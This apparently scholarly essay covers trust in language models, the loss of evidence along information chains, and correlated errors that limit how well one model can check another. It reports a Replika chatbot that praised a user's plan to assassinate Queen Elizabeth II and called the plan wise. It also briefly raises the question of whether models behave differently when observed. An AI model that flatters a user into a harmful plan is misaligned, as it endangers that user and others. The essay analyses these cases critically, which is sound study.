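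Whether we can trust a language model or only rely on it depends partly on what good faith requires. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that we can only rely on it, because trust, on Baier's account, is reliance on someone's goodwill towards us, and an AI system, unlike a doctor, has none. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the view that trusting an artefact is a category mistake. On this view, people who say they trust a bridge really trust those who designed and maintain it. The paper also warns that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to treat AI as human.

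In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a system that is reliably truthful, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its conclusions does the same job as a trustworthy person, whatever happens inside it. Freiman and Miller have proposed a middle position, "quasi-trust", which is more than reliance and less than full trust.

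In practice, good faith matters mainly because it predicts what a source will do when nobody is checking. We can test a model for this without settling whether it has goodwill, by comparing its behaviour when it has signs of being observed with its behaviour when it has none. Whether it has goodwill does matter for blame. If a model cannot betray anyone, a patient whom it misleads will want to know which people to hold responsible. The comparison with a bridge is less helpful here, because engineers find it harder to explain why a model gave a particular answer than why a bridge stands.

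### From a photograph to a decision

The physics paper can also illustrate how evidence gets lost as a claim moves through a network. The first two steps below happened. The other three are made up, but steps like them are common.

1. **From photographs to a count.** Physicists examined more than two million photographs of particle tracks, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charmed particles. A team member who doubted one of the 47 could look at the photograph again. For most of the other events, each group had to accept what the others reported.
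2. **From the count to the paper.** The team discarded doubtful events by fixed rules, which left 37, and calculated its result from those. The paper describes the rules and the equipment, so another physicist can judge the method. It leaves out the photographs, as well as most of the arguments the authors had about the analysis.
3. **From the paper to an archive.** A database stores the result, its margin of error and a reference. The journal's name tells users that reviewers accepted the paper. But William Bugg, one of the authors, expected a considerably better technique within three years, and the entry gives no hint of that.
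4. **From the archive to a model's summary.** Someone asks a model how many charmed particles a new experiment would produce. The model answers in a clear sentence, perhaps with a link. It may well omit the date and the margin of error. Marchal and colleagues note that current models often confuse established fact with inference, opinion and speculation, so the user may not learn that the figure rests on 37 events.
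5. **From the summary to a decision.** An official reads the answer and decides how much time on the accelerator to fund. By now the official's confidence depends mostly on the model's reputation, not the physicists'. It may also depend on office rules. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that machine outputs can gain authority simply because an organisation delegates work to the machine.

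Suppose that each of these five steps passes on a claim correctly 95 per cent of the time, that errors at different steps are independent, and that no later error happens to cancel an earlier one. The chance that a claim arrives intact is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

so nearly a quarter of the claims are wrong by the end, although every member is quite reliable. Now add a final check that finds and repairs 80 per cent of the errors and never spoils a correct claim:

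$$0.7738 + 0.8 \times 0.2262 \approx 0.955$$

This brings accuracy back to about 95 per cent. Without a check, the error rate at every step would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent to achieve the same accuracy.

Whether the errors are independent matters less here than one might expect. The share of claims that arrive intact must fall between 75 per cent, if no claim goes wrong more than once, and 95 per cent, if the same claims go wrong at every step.

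The assumption about the final check matters much more, because a checker can find an error only by comparing the claim with something from before the error. Someone who compares the official's understanding with the database entry can catch mistakes from the last two steps but none from the first three. Correcting 80 per cent of those mistakes would raise accuracy only to about 84 per cent. To do better, the checker needs the paper or the photographs, so losing them along the way severely limits what the check can catch.

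### Goldman's tests

The official cannot redo the physics, and might get a different answer from another source. Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the layperson could use. He wrote about people, but we can try using the same kinds of evidence to judge a model.

| Evidence | Used on a human expert | Used on a model |
|---|---|---|
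| Arguments | See who answers the other's objections | Weak, because models argue fluently whether right or wrong |
| Agreement | Ask whether other experts concur | Weak, because models may share sources and training |
| Appraisals by others | Look at degrees, posts and ratings | Fair, through published tests and audits |
| Interests | Ask who pays the expert | Fair for the company, poor for its effect on an answer |
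| Track record | See whether past claims came true | Good where the user later learns the answer |

A layperson can apply Goldman's first test without following the arguments. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to reply, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth answers as a sign, but a poor one, since a well-coached witness can give them too, and they are practically worthless for judging a model.

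The test of agreement has a trap, which Goldman illustrates with a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once we have heard the guru, a follower's agreement adds something only if

$$\frac{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{guru asserts it, and it is true})}{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{guru asserts it, and it is false})} > 1$$

A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and a thousand such followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Followers who agree only 80 per cent of the time also add nothing if they are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong. Agreement between two chatbots is rarely this uninformative, but a layperson has little way of telling how much evidence it adds.

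Interests are easier to find out about, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. With software, a company's interests may affect what users see without their knowing. Osler retells a story by the philosopher Robert Clowes about a version of Otto who keeps his favourite places in New York in an app instead of a notebook. When the company changes its free service, the app starts to show him a general top ten, which he follows as if it were his own list.

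Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson in 2000 could not work out whether a solar eclipse would occur in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. People who often get such predictions right must have some special knowledge. This test may be easier to apply to a model, because a user can ask it a hundred questions in an evening and check the answers against a reference work. The results are a guide only to similar questions, though, and the company may replace the model next month. For a question whose answer never becomes obvious, such as whether a drug slightly lowers the risk of a rare disease, the user has to rely on published appraisals and trust the people who made them.

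### Following wrong advice

These tests help only if people use them, and a confident wrong answer can mislead even specialists, as it did the radiologists who read mammograms with a supposed AI. A 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, which Margondai and colleagues summarise, covered 936 real uses of generative AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. A survey can't show which caused which, and people may have had more confidence in the AI on tasks that needed little thought.

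Long use of AI may also make people worse at checking its work. In another 2025 study of colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study included only nineteen doctors. The result is a reason to measure human checkers' skill regularly, but it doesn't prove that they lose it.

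Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, separates two things that a remedy might change: sensitivity, or how well a person can tell sound answers from unsound ones, and the criterion, or how readily the person accepts an answer. A general warning that AI makes mistakes probably affects mostly the criterion, making people more suspicious of sound and unsound answers alike. To improve sensitivity, people need knowledge or evidence that bears on the particular answer.

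Explanations do not always help people judge whether to rely on a model's answer. In experiments from 2021 to 2023 that Kubsch reviews, explanations and displays of confidence sometimes reduced over-reliance and sometimes made people accept more answers, whether or not they were correct. Marchal and colleagues suggest that some users ignore a complicated explanation, while others are reassured simply because there is one. A model's explanation may also be a plausible story made up to fit the answer, with little connection to how the model reached it.

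Models' stated confidence has been no better. In a 2024 study, it was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, regardless of accuracy. A user who sees 90 per cent beside both right and wrong answers can't use it to tell them apart. Newer models may do better, but the user would need to know how often answers given with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Wrong answers can be dangerous. Kubsch cites a 2026 audit in which physicians judged 5 to 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions to be unsafe.

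Kubsch concludes that the best safeguard is a person's own habit of evaluating what a source says, because a prompt built into one program stops working when the person switches to another. He concedes that nobody has yet measured this habit and tested it in the most important case, when the AI is confidently wrong. Relying on the habit also puts the burden on the people who know least, since someone with no background in a subject has nothing to compare the answer with.

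Citations look more promising, because they let a reader go back a step in the chain. In another 2026 study that Kubsch cites, a leading model drafted research proposals without access to the literature, and 44.5 per cent of its references were fabricated. This is close to a worst case, because a model that retrieves documents first should be less likely to invent them. The figure also reflects only whether the sources exist. A real source may not support the sentence that cites it, and one that does may still be wrong. Marchal and colleagues report that current tests mainly check whether a model's claims match the text it retrieved, and they want models to judge the reliability of their sources as well.

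Even clerical steps can introduce errors. In April 2025 Latham & Watkins, the law firm representing Anthropic, used Claude to format its legal citations. Claude got some of them wrong, and the mistakes came to light in court.

### Records that travel with a claim

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google propose that AI agents should earn trust through competence, falsifiability, and what they call epistemic virtue. Testers should measure competence in each field and keep measuring it as the world changes. An agent that learns of a new pope, for example, should also update what it says about the Church's views. To be falsifiable, an agent should be able to list its evidence, say how much weight it gave to conflicting sources, and state what would prove it wrong. Epistemic virtue includes honesty and a willingness to revise its views.

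They also want better provenance, the record of where a statement came from and what happened to it on the way. Their main proposals are:

- **Credentials.** Each agent carries a cryptographically secure identity that may give its owner or developer, its version and its main training data.
- **Signed chains.** Every agent or person who changes a document signs the change, so that a later reader can see who did what and on whose authority.
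- **Shared logs.** When one agent questions another, both record the question, its purpose, the answer and a summary of how the second agent produced it. If two agents disagree, a third can examine the logs.
- **Knowledge sanctuaries.** Libraries, universities and similar bodies maintain protected collections that people have vetted, so that there is something to compare new claims with.

In the physics example, such records could have carried the date, the margin of error and the 37 events to the official, and a checker could have gone back to the paper in seconds. This would be a large improvement, but a signature proves only who made a statement. If the physicists had misread their photographs, every later member could still have signed an exact copy of their mistake.

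The proposals about falsifiability are harder to carry out because nobody can yet reliably verify a model's account of its reasoning. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that detailed records could help governments or companies watch people. Few users will read a long record, so its main readers may be other agents, and people would then have to decide how far to rely on those agents.

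### When trust runs in a circle

Evidence gradually gets lost as it passes along a chain, but trust can also run in a circle that no evidence enters. Osler's example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 spent weeks discussing a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot service Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It also called his plan wise and told him he was well trained. On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and a police officer stopped him. Doctors found that he was suffering from psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

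In Osler's view, the delusion was distributed across Chail and his chatbot, Sarai. He used Sarai partly as a notebook for storing and developing the plan, and partly as a companion whose approval made the plan seem real to someone besides himself. We often use other people to check what is real, for instance when we ask whether they can hear a ringing noise too. A friend might have looked alarmed or asked awkward questions, but Sarai offered almost no resistance.

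Goldman's ratio explains why Sarai's approval was worthless as evidence. Sarai seems to have been about as likely to agree with Chail whether he was right or wrong, so weeks of agreement should not have made him more confident. The agreement would still have felt like evidence to him, because each reply looked like a second opinion.

One case involving a man who was already ill cannot show how often this happens, or whether he would have acted without the chatbot. One can also describe the case without the idea of a distributed delusion, by saying that he had a false belief and a program encouraged it. Osler's account does point out that the error began with the person, which studies of false outputs can miss. A more accurate model would not have helped much if it had still agreed with whatever he told it about himself.

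AI agents can form such a circle without people. Marchal and colleagues imagine an agent that is preparing a report on the mood of the market and comes across a fictional story about a company that is about to collapse. The agent reports it as news, other agents repeat the report, and soon the story seems to have many sources. Some agents might sell the company's shares, which would make the story look true. Signed provenance would help here, because anyone could trace the reports back to a single piece of fiction, but it would not have helped Chail, who knew where each message came from.

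## When several checks are worth more than one

A hundred agents that repeat the same fictional story about a failing company provide no more evidence than the first one did. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the parties could have erred separately. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models, one that accepts 10 per cent of false claims and one that accepts 5 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both models will accept the same false claim only 0.5 per cent of the time. If the better model makes only mistakes that the other also makes, both will accept it 5 per cent of the time, ten times as often. A user who sees only that the two models agree cannot tell which case applies.

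### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking several people comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. His theorem makes three assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is right.
- Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is more than a half.
- The voters err independently. Once we know the right answer, learning how one of them voted tells us nothing about how another will vote.

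It follows that a majority of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than any one of them, and that its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For five voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time, we add the chances that exactly five, four or three of them are right:

$$0.7^5 + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) \approx 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837$$

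So the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, or 98 per cent with 25 such voters. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and a majority of five is right only 32 per cent of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the assumptions of competence and independence are in tension. Suppose that a forged document misleads nearly everyone in 20 per cent of trials, so that each juror is right 10 per cent of the time in those trials and 85 per cent of the time in the others. Each juror is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the forgery makes them err together. A majority of five jurors is right in 78 per cent of trials, and even a jury of thousands could not do better than 80 per cent. We could restore independence by considering the trials with forgeries separately, but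 in those trials the jurors are not competent.

### The effective number of opinions

We can measure how far people err together by the correlation r between their errors. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, their errors average out to zero in the long run, each error has variance σ² (its average square), and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is

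$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the individual errors, and the second from the n(n−1) ways of pairing one person's error with another's. If m people erred independently, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the n correlated ones are worth:

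$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Correlation | 3 opinions | 10 opinions | 100 opinions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, no number of opinions is worth more than two independent ones. The formula is exact for averages of estimates but only a rough guide for votes.

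### Page's identity

The social scientist Scott Page popularised another way to see what a group gains from its differences:

$$(\text{average}-\text{truth})^2 = \text{average squared error} - \text{spread}$$

The spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their average. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 90, 100 and 125, which average 105.

| Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from 105 |
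|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 225 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 125 | 625 | 400 |
| Average | 241.7 | 216.7 |

The difference between the two averages is 25, which is the squared error of 105. This follows from simple algebra and holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the estimates are independent. The average therefore always does at least as well as a typical member, but it may not beat the best one, who was exactly right here. A small spread is not a sign of accuracy either, since three people who estimate 124, 125 and 126 agree closely but are all badly wrong.

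### How often language models err together

Accurate models often agree because they are often right. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, they will still both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions, according to a formula in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent. More accurate pairs tended to make more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

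Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. Other studies have measured the correlation between models' errors across questions more directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

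The study counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had given it. If the models all apply a looser standard for contradiction than people do, they will be marked wrong on the same pairs without having misread anything. This may explain part of the result, since about half of the errors that all nine models shared came from calling pairs contradictory when most people had not. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the nine were worth only 2.7 votes even on pairs that people found easy.

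Two or three effective votes can still be better than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping, and found a correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

The correlation also depends on the task. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair in Kohli's panel, with a correlation of 0.60. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared models on 62 different tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Anyone who wants two models to check each other therefore needs to measure their errors on the kind of work they will be checking.

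Even then, a correlation can mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation comes from the unpredictability of the events rather than from the models. If three forecasters each give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, they will all be off by 50 points in the same direction, whichever way it lands.

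Models can also often all be wrong together even when the correlations between their errors are low. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and each pair's errors are uncorrelated. If all three err independently, they are all wrong on an eighth of the questions. But if the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still uncorrelated, and all three are wrong on a quarter. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this rate cannot be determined from the correlations between pairs. The rate matters because voting, like any other method of choosing among the models' answers, fails when every answer is wrong. Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate expected from the correlations. That is only 17 problems out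 of 330, so the true rate is uncertain.

### Why models err alike, and what helps

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, use similar human feedback to make them helpful, and build them in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* proposes all three as causes of similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company, shared a basic design or were close in size, but these features and accuracy together explained only about a third to three-fifths of the variation. Some models also learn from text that other models wrote, which may be another cause. Separating these causes would require training otherwise similar models on different text, which would be expensive. There may be a simpler reason why more accurate models make more similar errors. As models improve, they stop making careless mistakes, and the errors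 that remain are on questions that are misleading or have a wrong answer in the key.

Combining models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights, using two methods to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other method, that share rose slightly. The two models' accuracy mattered about as much as their similarity.

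Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by ignoring model family names. They collected 38 models' replies to ordinary chat prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compress together than apart, as a sign of shared patterns. The measure predicted which models would give the same wrong answers on unrelated tests. Panels of five models chosen to be as different as possible gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable panels.

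Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues separately give each model pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two models accept both statements, they share at least one error. But this test misses the worse case, in which both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

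### Similar ideas

Many requests have no right answer, and the concern then is that models offer people too narrow a choice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the replies were in meaning. Replies from different models were, on average, 71 to 82 per cent similar. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

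Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two replies to the same request will look similar on this scale. Among pairs that expressed genuinely different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8, the level meant to indicate convergence. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, though about 80 per cent of the replies still mentioned a river in their newer set of models. Changing the prompt reliably made the replies more varied. Neither study compared the models with people, who might also mention a river.

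### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

If scientists take their ideas or methods from similar models, they might end up studying similar things. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences published since 1980. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But a sample of the papers that used AI spread 4.63 per cent less widely across a map of topics than papers that did not. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data.

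This is weaker evidence of narrowing than it seems. Only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI, and any group of papers that share a method, such as electron microscopy, might cover less ground than papers in general. The comparison does not show that science as a whole covers less ground than it would have without AI. Most of the period was also before language models were widely used.

Studies of the period since 2022 mostly suggest the opposite. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million papers and found no change in the variety of topics in physics and mathematics. Variety in computer science had been falling since well before 2022. It seemed to fall in biology and medicine too, but much of the apparent fall came from standard passages about licences and authors' roles. *Scientific exploration, collaboration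 and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists and found that the average number of fields each published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025. Publications also became less concentrated on a few topics. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI had broader interests, but this was already true before 2022, so AI may not be the reason.

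This could change if AI systems choose the questions themselves. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had five models generate 219,655 research ideas, each from a starting set of five papers. Although they asked the models for novel ideas, the results were 7.5 per cent less spread out than human papers in the same areas. The ideas were also closer to the starting papers than later human work was. The study's design may explain part of the lower spread, since an idea that draws on five papers will tend to fall between them. Four of the five models were also fairly small.

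### When sharing less helps

A community that concentrates on one idea does little harm if the idea is right. The danger is that it gives up too early on a better one. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this danger with computer models in 2007 and 2010. Imagine doctors who know how well an old treatment works but are unsure about a new one, which is in fact slightly better. In each round:

1. Each doctor gives a batch of patients whichever treatment she currently thinks is better.
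2. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
3. She updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.

Only doctors who try the new treatment produce evidence about it. If everyone hears about an early run of bad luck, they may all return to the old treatment and never discover that the new one is better. If the doctors form a ring and see only their two neighbours' results, some miss the bad news, carry on with the new treatment and may eventually convince the rest. Zollman found that such communities settled on the better treatment more often than fully connected ones, although they took longer.

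His historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

The benefit of sharing less depends heavily on the settings. Suppose the old treatment works for 50 per cent of patients and the new one for 60. The chance that fewer than half of ten patients recover on the new treatment is 17 per cent, so misleading results are common. If the new treatment works for 80 per cent, that chance is only 0.6 per cent, so there are few misleading results to keep from spreading. *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) found that the benefit did not hold up when such settings were varied, and calls reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation".

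The more general idea, that a group should keep considering several options for a while, has held up better. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by doing this, including sparse networks and people's reluctance to change their minds. But Zollman also found that limited sharing combined with very stubborn beliefs can stop a community from ever agreeing, and Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that delaying agreement on a successful theory also does harm.

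Sharing results can also lead people to produce fewer new ones. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2022) presents a model in which people who can see everyone else's results have less reason to run risky experiments of their own. Rewarding people for experimenting would remedy this without hiding anyone's results.

### Diversity without competence

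In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a model that people often cite as proof that diversity beats ability. Its simulated problem-solvers search a ring of numbers for the highest value. Each has a rule for how many places ahead to look, and when one gets stuck, another takes over. A group chosen at random often did better than a group of the best individuals, because the best used similar rules and got stuck in the same places.

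The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem behind the model is close to trivial given its assumptions, and that it doesn't support claims about real groups such as universities or companies. The theorem assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver can find an improvement. A large random group will contain all the solvers it needs, while the group of the best solvers may consist of copies of one solver. Thompson also argued that the computer experiment shows the value of randomness in a search, not the value of diversity among people.

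Defenders can reply that a model may explain how something is possible without showing that it is common. But Patrick Grim and colleagues later found that the result also depends on how the ring is filled. Hong and Page had used random numbers, so skill on one ring was of little use on another. When neighbouring numbers were more alike, skill carried over and groups of the best could win.

Page's own identity shows why competence matters. If a fourth person who estimates 20 joins the three who estimated 90, 100 and 125, the spread rises from 217 to 1,517. But the average falls to 83.75, and its squared error rises from 25 to 264, because the newcomer raises the average individual squared error by more than the spread.

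The same trade-off arises when choosing a checker. If a model and a checker judge true-or-false claims, with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 claims. A checker that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the model's, catches 69 of these errors and wrongly objects to 19 correct judgments. A checker that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but independently of the model, catches 80 and wrongly objects to 180. The less accurate checker catches more errors, but someone has to examine 260 objections instead of 88. If nobody has time to do that, the more accurate checker is probably the better choice, even though it shares more of the model's mistakes.

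## How a challenge is raised and answered

A checker's objections have no effect until someone acts on them. Nick Katz, a mathematician refereeing part of Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, exposed a gap in it by asking about a step he did not follow. Wiles had worked on the proof for seven years, mostly alone, without seeing the gap. Katz's question was effective because a journal had asked him to look for faults, and Wiles could not publish without answering it. Both men also agreed on what counts as a proof, and Wiles had to give one despite his reputation.

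### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, argues that science needs such exchanges because data alone never settle which theory is right. What the data are evidence for depends on background assumptions, and people rarely notice their own. She sets four conditions for criticism that can bring these assumptions to light:

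- **Venues.** There are publicly recognised places for criticising evidence, methods and reasoning.
- **Uptake.** The community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
- **Public standards.** Critics can appeal to standards that the community professes, and can also criticise the standards.
- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** Agreement must not come from political or economic power, or from shutting out dissenting perspectives.

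The last condition allows some people more say than others on some subjects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, any perspective has some initial claim to a hearing, but people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with or respond to criticism.

A chat with a language model is a poor place to raise a challenge because it is private. Ten thousand users can catch the same mistake without hearing about one another. An online code repository with a public list of reported faults is much better, since anyone can see which objections are still open. But having a venue doesn't guarantee that people will use it for criticism. The philosopher Miriam Solomon studied the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health and found that they tended to take place after researchers had already agreed.

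Models do particularly badly on uptake. A model that apologises for an error and repeats it in its next conversation has not met this condition, because its weights have not changed. The network around the model can still meet it if a scaffold saves the correction in a file that the model reads next time, or if the company uses the correction in training. Changing an answer is also not enough, since a model that gives way to every objection would give way to a bad one too. Someone who defends the original answer with good reasons has taken up the criticism better than someone who drops the answer to be agreeable.

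Public standards are easier to find in mathematics, where Lean checks everyone's proofs by the same rules, than in medical advice from a model whose instructions users cannot see. A critic of that advice can't tell whether a cautious answer reflects the evidence or the company's policy.

Longino's condition of equality of authority does not require giving a thousand copies of one model a thousand voices, nor should they get them, because the condition protects perspectives rather than individuals. A hospital falls short of the condition if it lets nurses read a model's recommendations but accepts objections only from doctors.

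Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement about standards that depend on context. It seems right that a community could meet all four conditions and still be wrong. The conditions are more useful for identifying agreement that is worth little. Solomon goes further in her disagreement, judging a community by whether the theories it accepts succeed empirically. She thinks a stubborn scientist who never concedes may help the community by keeping awkward data in view.

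### Whether a model can take part

Longino wrote about communities of people, and it is debatable whether a model can belong to one. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models cannot reflect on the reasons for what they produce, and that all they do is reliably transmit information whose basis was established in advance. Marchal and colleagues set understanding aside and define an epistemic agent as something that pursues goals, such as acquiring information, without sustained human input and that changes what others come to know.

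The second part of Hila's claim is out of date, since AI agents have now proved new theorems, as in the Navier–Stokes case. The part about understanding is harder to test, but understanding hardly matters for raising objections. If a model's objection is that a drug trial counted some patients twice, anyone with the list of patients can check whether it did.

Answering objections is different from raising them, because whoever answers has to stand by the answer. We can hold a person to a point she conceded last week, and she loses credibility if she goes back on it. A model that starts every conversation afresh can't be held to an earlier concession, and as far as anyone knows, it loses nothing when people stop believing it. Such a model is a tool for criticism, rather like a plagiarism detector. An agent with a lasting memory and a public record comes closer to being a party to the argument.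 Otherwise the party is whichever person or company can change how the model behaves, and users should send their objections there.

### Reasoning as a way to persuade

In 2011, the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved for exchanges like the one between Katz and Wiles.

1. People depend on what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or dishonest.
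2. Listeners therefore evaluate what they hear and who is speaking, which Sperber calls epistemic vigilance. (Kubsch applies the same idea to people who read a model's answers.)
3. A speaker whom listeners do not fully trust can still convince them by giving reasons that they can judge for themselves.
4. Reasoning evolved mainly for producing such reasons and judging other people's.
5. So we should expect people to be biased and lazy when they argue for their own view, but demanding when they assess someone else's.

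Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested the last step in 2016. People solved reasoning problems and explained their answers, then assessed what they thought were other people's arguments. One of these was their own. Of those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was invalid.

The best-known evidence about groups comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

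In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this puzzle to students. Only 9 per cent of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. Discussion seems to have produced some solutions that no member had at the start, rather than only spreading one member's answer to the rest. If each student has a 9 per cent chance of solving the puzzle, only about 40 per cent of such groups would include anyone who could solve it alone. However, the study had only 20 groups.

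Critics reply that the puzzle has an answer anyone can verify once they hear the explanation, whereas in politics, like-minded people often come out of a discussion with more extreme views. Mercier and Sperber accept this, and say that arguing helps when people already disagree and want to get it right. A more basic criticism is that groups' success is weak evidence of how reasoning evolved. Reasoning might have evolved for planning a hunt and also happen to work better in company. Bias towards one's own side might even be a handicap in an argument, since a speaker who cannot see the weak points in her case will not prepare for them. Mercier and Sperber answer that letting other people find the weak points, and dealing only with those they raise, saves effort.

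If people judge arguments better than they produce them, an institution should separate the two jobs, whether or not one accepts the evolutionary explanation.

### Debate among models

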